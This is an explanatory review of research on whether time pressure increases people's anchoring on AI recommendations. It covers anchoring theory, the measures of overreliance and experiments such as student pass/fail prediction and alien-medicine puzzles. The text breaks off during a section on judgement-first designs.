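# Time pressure and anchoring on AI recommendations

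## What anchoring on AI advice is and how it is measured

People who make a judgement with an AI recommendation in front of them tend to settle close to it. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull of an early value on a later judgement. Researchers have run experiments to test whether AI advice influences people more when they are short of time. The answer matters wherever people have to catch the AI's mistakes while working through many cases.

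*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes fraud-monitoring systems in multinational companies that analyse tens of thousands of invoices a day. Only a small fraction are flagged, but these can still be too many for the experts who have to validate them. A reviewer might have twenty seconds for a file that opens with the AI's answer, "high risk". She glances at the supplier and the amount, and confirms. She may have checked the invoice and come to the same view, started from "high risk" and run out of time before she found the reason to reject it, or barely looked. Her click is the same in each case, and much of the research in this field tries to distinguish between them.

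### Anchoring and automation bias

The term "anchoring" comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They observed that people often estimate by adjusting an initial value, and typically adjust too little, so their answers are biased towards that value. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The subjects then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

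In a second demonstration, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. With no anchor supplied, the students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result. Tversky and Kahneman used the five-second limit to force a quick estimate and reported no group with more time, so the task illustrates anchoring under a deadline but doesn't show that the deadline made it worse.

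A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, whereas an AI's answer usually does carry some information about the case. Moving towards it is then partly just good sense, and the word anchoring should cover only the pull beyond what the evidence warrants. Rastogi and colleagues put this into a formula. A person choosing between two answers weighs the contents of the file, the AI's output and their own prior belief:

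odds = (file ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

Each ratio compares how strongly one item supports the first answer with how strongly it supports the second. For a rational person, all three exponents equal 1. An anchored person has β above 1, which means they give the AI's output more weight than it warrants.

For example, suppose the AI's "fraud" label is four times as likely to appear on a fraudulent invoice as on a sound one, the file's contents are five times as likely if the invoice is sound, and the prior odds are even. With β at 1, the odds of fraud are 4 × 1/5, or 0.8, and the reviewer should overrule the AI. With β at 1.5, the AI's likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 8, the odds become 1.6, and she confirms the label. Researchers cannot observe β directly, so they infer it from behaviour using the measures below.

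Automation bias is a related idea from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), shortens the definition to a tendency to over-rely on automation. Here the term means the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own checking.

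*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but the two overlap only partly, mostly in commission errors. Anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting point, and a reviewer who accepts the AI's "high risk" rating without opening the file never began to adjust. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) ties complacency, a related lapse, to multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The difference ought to matter for remedies, because ten more seconds could help someone who is still adjusting away from the AI's answer, but there is less reason to expect them to help someone whose attention is elsewhere.

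### What counts as time pressure

Time pressure here means any limit or signal that leaves people less time than they would choose to take. Researchers have created it in quite different ways, which affects how their results can be interpreted.

The simplest form of time pressure is a strict time limit on each case. Rastogi and colleagues gave participants 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, which a pilot study suggested would range from the bare minimum needed to a sufficient amount of time. Participants could not move on before the time ended, so answering quickly did not save them any time.

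A softer form of time pressure is a visible timer that people may overrun. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through logic rules. For each alien, a timer counted down from a "recommended time" of 60 seconds. It turned orange at ten seconds and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers, and participants could still answer. The timer was a nudge, and its strength presumably varies a good deal from person to person.

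The same screen showed a second clock for the whole block of cases, which lasted 5 minutes in one experiment and 20 in the other. This deadline was for the task, so people could choose how to divide the time among the cases. Participants without time pressure had blocks of the same length but saw no clocks, so the experiments compared people who saw the time running out with people who did not.

A queue of cases adds pressure even without a time limit, since every minute spent on one file leaves less time for the others. The alien task also had some of this pressure, because the instructions stressed treating as many patients as possible and the best performer in each condition earned a $3 bonus. For the invoice reviewer, the queue may be the only source of pressure.

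Researchers can also restrict how long people look at the evidence. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separates the time for initial observation from the time for the final decision. Seeing an image for only two seconds leaves people with a weak judgement of their own, while a short decision period leaves them little time to weigh the advice. The two limits may therefore affect reliance differently.

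Financial incentives can create some of the same pressure as a time limit. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) asked people to sort genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones and, in one condition, paid a bonus for correct answers given within a time limit. That condition alone can't separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the bonus.

### Advice first or judgement first

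In an advice-first design, such as the invoice reviewer's, the AI's recommendation is on screen before the person decides. In a judgement-first design, the person records an answer, then sees the recommendation and may revise. Swaroop and colleagues call these "AI-before" and "AI-after". In their timed version of AI-after, people had 20 seconds to revise.

When people see the AI's advice before making their own judgement, the obvious anchor is the AI's answer. When they judge first, their own answer can anchor them just as strongly, which protects them against bad advice but can also keep them from using good advice.

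The order also determines what researchers can measure. In a judgement-first design, people answer before seeing the advice, so researchers can measure how far they then move. In an advice-first design, researchers have to infer what people would have answered alone, either from a group that worked without the AI or from cases where the person plainly had grounds to disagree. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images unaided, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates to help them. This provided a first estimate without asking the experts to commit to it moments before seeing the advice. However, the measured change includes some noise, because two unaided estimates made weeks apart would also differ, and the study had no second unaided round to show by how much.

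### The measures

Five measures recur in this literature. They differ in which cases they count and in what a study must record.

| Measure | Definition | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of all cases in which the final answer equals the AI's answer | The two answers |
| Overreliance rate | Share of wrong-advice cases in which the person gives the AI's answer | The true answers and enough wrong advice |
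| Correction rate | Share of wrong-advice cases in which the person gives the right answer | The true answers and enough wrong advice |
| Weight of advice | (final − first) / (advice − first) | Numerical answers and a first estimate |
| Negative consultation | A right first judgement changed to a wrong one after wrong advice | A first judgement and the true answer |

Agreement with the AI is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to interpret, because two competent judges agree most of the time anyway. Rastogi and colleagues therefore count agreement as anchoring only when the person has reason to choose differently. They first trained participants to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class. Then they took 8 of the 36 test cases, all of medium difficulty and all predicted correctly by the AI, and reversed the prediction shown on screen. Participants who agreed with a reversed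 prediction are unlikely to have reached the same answer independently.

The overreliance rate counts only how often people follow bad advice, but not all researchers define bad advice the same way. In the alien task, a patient could have two acceptable medicines, one better than the other. The AI recommended the best one in 60% of cases, the second-best in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Swaroop and colleagues count following either of the last two as overreliance, so about half of the advice they treat as bad would have earned half marks. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with rates based on wrong advice alone.

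In a task with two possible answers, the correction rate and the overreliance rate add up to 100%. With more answers, a person can reject the AI's suggestion and still be wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of images correctly when the AI suggested the wrong category. This figure is a correction rate, but the remaining 54.5% may not all be overreliance, because the rating scale has several categories and some radiologists may have chosen a third one. Neither rate proves that the advice caused a mistake. A hard case can lead an unaided person to the same wrong answer, which is why a group without AI is useful.

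Weight of advice suits tasks with a numerical answer. It measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, and Rosbach and colleagues trace it to Harvey and Fischer in 1997. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI then gives 60% and the pathologist settles on 52%, the weight is (52 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 12/20 = 0.6. A weight of 0 is no movement and 1 is full adoption. The formula doesn't include how good the AI is compared with the pathologist, so it can't show whether 0.6 is too much.

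The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, so cases where the person and the AI agreed from the outset drop out. When the two are close, small changes in the final answer can produce large weights. For example, a first estimate of 58, advice of 60 and a final answer of 65 give a weight of 3.5. The weight is above 1 whenever the person moves past the advice, and negative when they move away from it. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which simplifies the statistics but, as Rosbach and colleagues warn, can hide the true size of the effect.

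A normalised version avoids clipping. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. In the example it again gives 0.6. But because it uses absolute distances, it can't distinguish a pathologist who distrusted the AI from one who partly believed it. If both start from 40 and receive advice of 60, one who retreats to 30 scores 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25, and one who advances to 45 also scores 5/(15 + 5) = 0.25. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fit a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the AI's estimate, and use the AI's coefficient as its weight. This weight is harder to estimate when the pathologist and the AI judge the same image, because their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

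Negative consultations, in which bad advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, come closest to the harm people worry about. Goddard and colleagues proposed counting them to measure automation bias. In the pathology study, an estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since direct DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells. The researchers divided negative consultations by all AI-assisted estimates, including the many where the advice was fine, which keeps the rate low. For example, if 20 cases in 100 combine a right first judgement with wrong advice and 5 of those judgements become wrong, the rate is 5%, even though the advice did harm in a quarter of the cases where it could have.

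### Why the measures can part ways

Suppose the invoice reviewer handles 100 files and the AI is right on 70 of them. With ample time she accepts 56 of the 70 right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Her agreement rate is 68% and her overreliance rate 40%. Under pressure she accepts 63 of the right answers and again 12 of the wrong ones. Agreement has risen to 75%, overreliance has stayed at 40%, and her accuracy has gone up from 74% to 81%, because she now throws out fewer good recommendations. Had all the extra agreement fallen on wrong answers instead, agreement would still be 75%, but overreliance would be 63% and accuracy 67%. Rastogi and colleagues make the same split algebraically when there are two possible answers:

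accuracy = P(agree | AI right) × P(AI right) + [1 − P(agree | AI wrong)] × P(AI wrong)

More agreement raises the first term and lowers the second, and the total agreement rate does not reveal which of them moved.

Weight of advice can also rise without more negative consultations, because a consultation is negative only if the advice moves a correct first estimate across the 25% threshold. For example, an image might have a true value below 25%, a first estimate of 15% and an AI estimate of 35%. A pathologist who gives the advice a weight of 0.2 ends at 19%, and one who gives it 0.4 ends at 23%, so both stay correctly below the threshold. Only a weight above 0.5 makes the case a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, but negative consultations did not become more frequent.

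## Why less time could strengthen reliance, and when that is sensible

The pathologists who relied more on the AI under time pressure may have run out of time to move away from its estimates. Or they may have sensed that their own hurried estimates were poor and sensibly given the AI's estimates more weight. These explanations are hard to tell apart because they lead to much the same behaviour.

### Adjusting until an answer seems good enough

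Tversky and Kahneman observed that people adjust too little from a starting value, but why they stop early remained unclear. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, proposed that people stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, which they know is too high, and work downwards. If anything between −10°C and −40°C seems plausible to them, they will stop near −10°C, the end of that range closest to 0°C.

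Simmons and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, describe adjustment from an anchor as a loop in which a person tests whether the current estimate is good enough, moves further from the anchor if it isn't, and tests again. Each round takes effort, and Epley and Gilovich found that people stop at the first plausible value unless they are both able and willing to look for a better one. Time pressure should make them less able to look. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, credit this research with showing that time pressure, alcohol and cognitive load (a second demand on attention) all make adjustments smaller.

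Those findings have not held up well. The entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists two attempts to repeat the 2006 work, one failed and one mixed. The failed attempt found evidence that warning people about anchoring does not change how far they adjust. The mixed one found strong anchoring, but no sign that it depended on warnings or cognitive load. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that people woken during the night were no more anchored than usual. Anchoring itself is robust, but there is less support for the claim relevant to time pressure, that anchoring grows when mental resources are short.

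The theory also may not cover AI advice at all. The 2006 experiments used anchors that people came up with themselves, such as 0°C for the freezing point of vodka. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich had argued that uncertain values from an outside source don't trigger adjustment, and an AI's recommendation comes from outside. Simmons and colleagues later found that people who are motivated to be accurate do adjust further from supplied anchors if they know which direction to adjust. Extra time might therefore help a reviewer who doubts the label "high risk", and can only adjust downward, more than a pathologist who doubts an estimate of 60% and may not know whether the truth is higher or lower.

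The main rival theory for supplied anchors is selective accessibility. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* describes it as a process in which people treat the anchor as a possible answer, which brings to mind the knowledge that fits it. The reviewer who reads "high risk" would think of the supplier's missing paperwork before its ten years of sound invoices. More time wouldn't necessarily help her, because she could spend it going over one-sided evidence. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. That paper argues that insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility both occur, while Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider selective accessibility already falsified.

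### Stopping early as a trade-off

Lieder and colleagues start from the fact that thinking takes time, and ask how much adjustment is worth the trouble. In their model, a person's knowledge about a quantity is a probability distribution, and the cost of an error is the distance between the estimate and the truth. The person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change. They are more likely to accept the change if the new value is more plausible and the current one less so. After enough steps the estimate is right on average, wherever it started. But every step uses up time, so the person chooses the number of steps that minimises

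expected error after the last step + (number of steps × time cost of one step)

Lieder and colleagues calculate that the best number of steps is very small, so the final estimate stays biased towards the anchor even though the person has used their time as well as possible. In their account, people settle beforehand on an amount of effort that works well on average, whereas in Epley and Gilovich's, people stop as soon as a value looks plausible.

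A simpler invented rule shows the effect of time pressure in such a model. Suppose an AI values an item on an invoice at £200, and a full check would bring the reviewer to the right figure, £100. Each step of checking closes 20% of the remaining gap, so the first step removes £20 of the error, the third £12.80, the fourth £10.24, the eighth £4.19 and the ninth £3.36. She stops when the next step would remove less error than her time is worth. If the time for one step is worth £4 to her, she takes eight steps and stops at £117, with 17% of the gap left. If a long queue raises that to £12, she takes three and stops at £151, with 51% left.

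Under the model, the reviewer makes no mistake in either case, but that conclusion depends on whose interests the model includes. She feels the pressure of the queue, while her employer or the supplier may bear the losses from her errors, so the stopping point that suits her could be too early for others.

The same mechanism can also reduce reliance on AI. In a judgement-first design, people start from their own answer and adjust towards the AI's advice, so cutting that adjustment short would leave them closer to their own view. This may be one reason the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time constraints and another in which they relied on it less.

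### Experiments that found no effect of time

Röseler and colleagues turned the adjustment theory into a formula so that they could test it. A person moves away from the anchor in steps of a fixed size, with a pause before each, and takes a limited number of steps:

adjustment after t seconds = (whole number of pauses in t) × step size, up to number of steps × step size

A person who adjusts by 10 points every two seconds and stops after six steps has moved 20 points after five seconds and 60 points after twelve. Cutting the time allowed from sixty seconds to fifteen would change nothing, while cutting it to six would halve the adjustment. A time limit therefore reduces adjustment only if it interrupts people before they would have stopped on their own.

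Equal steps are a simplification. Röseler and colleagues reanalysed an earlier price-negotiation study by Frech and colleagues, in which participants recorded every adjustment they made, and found that later steps were smaller, as in the £200 example.

Röseler and colleagues then ran four preregistered studies with a total of 898 participants, and none showed stronger anchoring under time pressure. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint about twice or half the true length and learning whether the true length was above or below it. One group had no time limit, and the other had about two minutes for 30 rivers, though the analysis used only the first six. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones. The gap was slightly larger in the time-pressure group, at 1,629 km, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

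The time limit in that study may have been too weak to matter. The limited group finished in a median of 124 seconds, against 266 for the unlimited group. But most people in the limited group gave answers for only 12 to 17 rivers, while almost everyone in the unlimited group gave answers for all 30. The time per river was therefore similar, at roughly seven to ten seconds with the limit and nine without it. The limited group also reported feeling no more time pressure than the unlimited group.

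The other three studies limited the time for each item, which should be a better test. But time pressure can only strengthen an anchoring effect that exists, and only one of these studies, which used standard anchoring questions, found a clear one. The effect was mixed when people answered on a visual scale and absent when they chose between two options. None of the four studies rewarded accuracy, so people without a time limit had little reason to keep adjusting. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the theory, though not the general idea of adjustment.

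A shop experiment also failed to find the expected effect. Zong and Guo (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment*, recruited 240 shoppers at a Huawei store in China, who tried out three products and judged their prices. Two-thirds of them first said whether each price was above or below a figure, set at about twice the real price for some and half for others. The rest saw no figure. Half of all the shoppers were limited to 870 seconds to try the products and 47 seconds to judge the prices, half the average times in a pilot.

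Zong and Guo measured anchoring with an index that is 0 if the figure has no effect on estimates and 1 if estimates move all the way to it.

| Product | High figure, with limit | High figure, no limit | Low figure, with limit | Low figure, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR glasses | 0.380 | 0.271 | 0.306 | 0.237 |
| Body-fat scale | 0.282 | 0.362 | 0.243 | 0.293 |
| Wireless headset | 0.279 | 0.384 | 0.245 | 0.315 |

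Anchoring was stronger under time pressure for the glasses and weaker for the other two products. These differences are small compared with the variation within each group, and Zong and Guo rejected their hypothesis that time pressure affects anchoring. They report no statistical test of the differences, so the result is better read as a failure to find an effect than as evidence that there is none. The time limit also gave shoppers less time with the products, so it could have changed what they knew about them as well as how far they adjusted from the anchor.

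Only three of the earlier tests that Röseler and colleagues review clearly support the idea that time pressure strengthens anchoring. One later failed to replicate, and another, by Lieder's group, used an unusual task. In the third, *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, Yik and colleagues (2019) asked people to infer what characters in stories were feeling, and found stronger anchoring among those who had to finish within a fixed time. The anchors were words, not numbers. None of this research involved AI advice, and it gives only weak grounds for expecting time pressure to strengthen anchoring on AI recommendations.

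### Why a hurried person should sometimes defer

Rastogi and colleagues use a formula to combine the file, the AI's output and the person's prior belief. An exponent above 1 on the AI's output represents anchoring and counts some of the AI's evidence more than once. For example, an exponent of 2 squares the output's likelihood ratio, as if a second, independent AI had looked at the case and given the same answer. As the exponent grows without limit, the person agrees with the AI every time.

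Rastogi and colleagues fit other biases into the same formula. An exponent above 1 on the prior represents confirmation bias, in which people hold too firmly to what they already believed, and selective accessibility distorts the weight on the file. They also assume that the person perceives the file and the AI's output as independent evidence. This assumption is often doubtful because the AI's output is usually based on the same file. If the AI flagged an invoice because of an odd amount that the reviewer also noticed, she may count the odd amount twice even if every exponent is 1.

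Time pressure can change the outcome without changing any exponent. In the invoice example from the previous section, the AI's label favoured fraud by four to one and the file favoured a sound invoice by five to one, so the reviewer should have overruled the AI. Suppose that in twenty seconds she finds only enough of that evidence to favour a sound invoice by two to one. The odds of fraud are now 4 × 1/2, or 2, and she should accept the label. She weighs everything she found correctly, but because the time limit made her miss some of the evidence, she agrees with an answer she would have rejected with more time.

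The same holds for numerical estimates. If two estimates are independent and neither leans consistently high or low, the average error is smallest when the weight on the advice is

(person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If a pathologist and an AI are both typically off by 10 points, their estimates should count equally, so the AI's advice should get a weight of 0.5. If working quickly doubles the pathologist's typical error to 20 points, the right weight for the AI rises to 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues note that 0.5 is generally a rational weight for well-meant, independent advice, but that people on average move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. For someone who starts at 0.3, relying more on the AI under time pressure could correct a habit of giving good advice too little weight.

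### When more agreement raises accuracy

Whether extra agreement helps depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones when she has ample time, and 96% and 60% when she has little. With these invented rates, the accuracy formula from the previous section gives the following results for three AIs of different accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Agreement, ample time | Agreement, little time | Accuracy, ample time | Accuracy, little time |
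|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.870 | 0.904 |
| 0.77 | 0.785 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.816 | 0.780 | 0.736 |

Agreement rises in every row, while accuracy rises in the top row and falls in the bottom one. With less time, the reviewer gains 6 points on cases where the AI is right and loses 20 on cases where it is wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy, she breaks even when 0.06p = 0.20(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.77. With the best AI in the table, her careful checking lowered accuracy to 0.87 from the 0.90 the AI would have scored alone.

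The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to about 0.94, and time pressure makes outcomes worse even with an AI that is right 90% of the time. In fraud or medicine, the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful, so a rise in overall accuracy doesn't show whether the extra reliance helped.

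### Telling anchoring from sensible deference

Rastogi and colleagues use the agreement rate to measure anchoring because, in their model, agreement rises as the exponent on the AI's output rises. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more anchoring, since agreement also rises when a person has seen less of the evidence or has good reason to think the AI reliable. Rastogi and colleagues remove some of this ambiguity by counting only cases where people have the knowledge to disagree. Some remains, because a person who could spot an error in 25 seconds may not spot it in 10.

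Whether it is sensible to follow an AI depends on how accurate people believe it is. In their experiment, participants were told at the start that the AI was 85% accurate, and the training cases bore this out, but only 58.3% of the predictions they saw in the test were right. If the AI is equally accurate on passes and fails, a prediction favours its answer by 5.7 to 1 at 85% accuracy, but by only 1.4 to 1 at 58.3%. A participant whose own reading of a student's record favoured the opposite answer by 3 to 1 should therefore follow the AI if it is 85% accurate and overrule it if it is 58.3% accurate. Some of the agreement in that experiment may reflect trust that was reasonable but misplaced.

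Even the overreliance rate can mislead. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, is right 85% of the time when she is unhurried and 70% of the time when she has twenty seconds, and that an AI with independent errors is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, the AI is right in 41% of cases if she is unhurried and 63% if she is rushed. If she has no other information, she should keep her own answer when she has time and take the AI's when she doesn't. Her overreliance rate would then rise from 15% to 100% under time pressure, because she would accept every wrong answer the AI gives. But her accuracy would be 80%, compared with 70% if she kept her own rushed answers.

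In practice, a reviewer will be surer of some cases than others, so she could do better than apply one rule to all of them. If she can tell when her own evidence is strong, she should stick with her own judgment on those cases even when rushed, whereas an anchored reviewer would defer to the AI on them too.

To separate sensible deference from anchoring, an experiment needs to record how often people accept right and wrong advice at each time limit, and how well similar people do without the AI under the same limits. Without that unaided group, researchers can't tell whether a rushed person was right to trust the AI more than themselves. They also need to know how accurate participants believed the AI was, and ideally to vary that belief. People who defer sensibly should agree less with an AI they know is less accurate, and should ignore one they know answers at random. If their judgements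 still shift towards the random answers, and shift more when time is short, sensible deference can't explain the result.

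## Experiments that shorten the time per case while the advice is on screen

Two research teams have shortened the time per case while the AI's answer was on screen from the start, as it is for the invoice reviewer. Rastogi and colleagues gave people a fixed number of seconds for each case. Swaroop and colleagues showed participants clocks that they could overrun. Some of their participants worked under the same clocks without AI, which helps show whether any extra reliance was sensible.

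### Ten to twenty-five seconds per student

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Each student's record listed ten facts, including past failures, absences, weekly hours of study and the parents' education and jobs. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, based on the same ten facts.

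Participants first practised on 15 students, predicting each result without the AI's help and then seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view, in four blocks of nine. The blocks allowed 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in an order randomised for each person. Everyone saw the same students in the same order, so roughly a dozen people judged each student under each time limit. In a sample this small, that keeps a few hard cases from being concentrated under one limit.

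Every block contained two of the eight predictions that the researchers had reversed. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25, so overreliance on them fell from 52% to 33%. In a straight-line fit across the four time limits, disagreement rose by 1 percentage point per second (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8), or 15 points from the shortest limit to the longest.

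Over 15 seconds, that wide interval allows for a gain of 1.5 to 27 points. People made only 94 decisions on planted errors at each limit (47 people, two each), and the difference between 48% and 67% is about 18 decisions. The experiment provides decent evidence that longer limits helped, but little evidence of how much.

With a 10-second limit, people disagreed with about half of the reversed predictions but only about 10% of the other 28. If they had been guessing, they would have rejected about half of both groups, so 10 seconds was evidently enough for many participants to notice that something was wrong with the reversed ones.

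On the other 28 predictions, extra time made no difference. Disagreement stayed near 10% at every limit, even though some of these predictions were wrong. The 58.3% accuracy that Rastogi and colleagues report means that 21 of the 36 predictions were right and 15 were wrong. They planted 8 of the wrong ones, so the other 7 must have been the AI's own errors. Disagreement with 10% of 28 predictions is about three per participant. Even if all three were among the AI's own errors, participants accepted more than half of those errors, whether they had 10 seconds or 25.

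The AI's own errors were probably much harder to spot than the reversed predictions. The AI worked from facts that participants could also read, so it was wrong about students whose results didn't match their records, such as one who failed despite having no past failures and few absences. Nothing on the screen would have shown participants that the prediction for that student was wrong. The reversed predictions contradicted the record, so anyone who had learned the pattern during practice had reason to reject them.

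Extra seconds therefore helped people use knowledge they already had. They would help the invoice reviewer if the file contained evidence against the "high risk" label and she knew how to read it, but not if the AI was wrong for reasons that don't appear in the file.

The agreement rate also reveals little when planted cases are mixed with ordinary ones. Across a whole block, it fell only from about 82% at 10 seconds to 77% at 25 seconds, because seven in every nine predictions were ones that people almost always accepted.

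Participants also had little reason to stop early, since they had to wait out the full time on each student. When the researchers asked afterwards how often they had used all the time available, 15 said frequently, 24 occasionally, 6 rarely and 2 never. Most participants must therefore often have spent part of a 25-second case waiting with the student's record still in front of them, and some may have reread it and changed their minds.

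The gain may therefore come partly from the forced wait, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the longer limit. A reviewer with 25 seconds per invoice and a long queue could confirm the label after five seconds and open the next file. A longer limit might help her much less than it helped participants who had to wait.

This experiment had no group without AI, and the no-AI group in the team's second experiment had 25 seconds for every case, so nobody knows how well people with 10 seconds and no AI would have judged these eight students. Rastogi and colleagues take the result as evidence that more time reduces anchoring. The result is consistent with that view, but hurried people may just have taken in less of the record.

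### Clocks that people could overrun

The alien puzzles used by Swaroop and colleagues took longer, around a minute each. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules that participants had to chain together. Certain symptoms implied an intermediate one, such as low blood pressure, which combined with others to indicate a medicine. The AI named a medicine and the intermediate symptom that led to it, so people could quickly check that the medicine would work. Checking that it was the best one took longer, especially on the puzzles designed to be hard, where people had to work through many alternatives.

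People in this task can therefore overrely on the AI's advice even after some checking. Someone who confirmed that a second-best medicine worked and moved on had stopped at the first acceptable answer, much as Epley and Gilovich suggest people do when they adjust from an anchor.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without clocks. One group always saw the AI's advice before judging, another always judged before seeing it, and a third got a random mix of advice-first, judgement-first and unaided puzzles. A smaller group worked without AI throughout. In the advice-first group, the overreliance rate was 0.51 without clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.13). The rate rose by similar amounts in the other two AI groups, from 0.37 to 0.42 with judgement first and from 0.59 to 0.65 with the mix.

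Alternating the shifts may have hidden a larger effect. People who started without clocks were significantly faster in their second shift without clocks, which came after a timed one, than in their first, and they performed much as they did under pressure. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learned to work quickly and kept the habit after the clocks were removed. Whether someone was a heavy relier in a first shift with clocks predicted whether they would be one in the remaining three (p = 0.006), but their behaviour in a first shift without clocks did not (p = 0.64).

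Practice could explain part of this. Most people would solve such puzzles faster in their third shift than in their first, and no group did all four shifts without clocks. The two predictions are based on 59 and 41 people, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. If the habit is real, though, a quiet afternoon may not restore careful checking in someone who has rushed all morning.

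To prevent this carry-over, Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked a single 20-minute shift, with or without clocks. The AI alone scored about 0.70, with half marks for second-best medicines.

| Group | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks | Seconds per alien, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
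| Unaided | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| Advice-first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Judgement-first | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 |

When the advice came first, overreliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 under time pressure (p = 0.008), which is the clearest evidence from either team that time pressure makes people follow more bad advice. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 29 percentage points for the increase, so again the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

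The clocks seem to have acted more as a signal to hurry than as a limit. When advice came first, people who saw the clocks averaged 41 seconds per alien, although the recommended time was 60. Most of the time, they chose to stop before the limit interrupted them. This fits the trade-off between error and time that Lieder and colleagues describe better than it fits Röseler and colleagues' formula, in which the limit would have to interrupt them.

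Under time pressure, accuracy with advice first fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Bad advice made up 40% of recommendations, so an 18-point rise in overreliance means people followed bad recommendations for about seven more of every 100 aliens. If they would otherwise have found the best medicine, they would lose half a point each time the recommended one was second-best and a full point each time it was wrong, so accuracy should have dropped by 0.04 to 0.07. The actual drop of 0.03 was slightly smaller, perhaps because hurried people also accepted more of the good advice, or because some of them would not have found the best medicine anyway.

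Unaided accuracy fell much further, from 0.66 to 0.51, so the AI's lead over an unaided person grew from 4 to 19 percentage points. Some of the extra overreliance may therefore have been sensible deference to the AI. Hurried people were not simply copying it, because they would then have scored about 0.70.

This reading calls for caution because only about 40 of the 316 people worked unaided, and in the first experiment unaided accuracy was nearly the same without the clocks (0.58) as with them (0.59). Swaroop and colleagues also kept the AI equally accurate throughout, so they couldn't test whether rushed people would defer less to a worse one.

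### Judging first under the same clocks

Clocks had a smaller effect on people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their overreliance rate rose from 0.36 to 0.44, an increase that Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. With clocks on screen, people followed bad advice significantly more often when the advice came first than when they answered first (0.59 against 0.44, p = 0.04).

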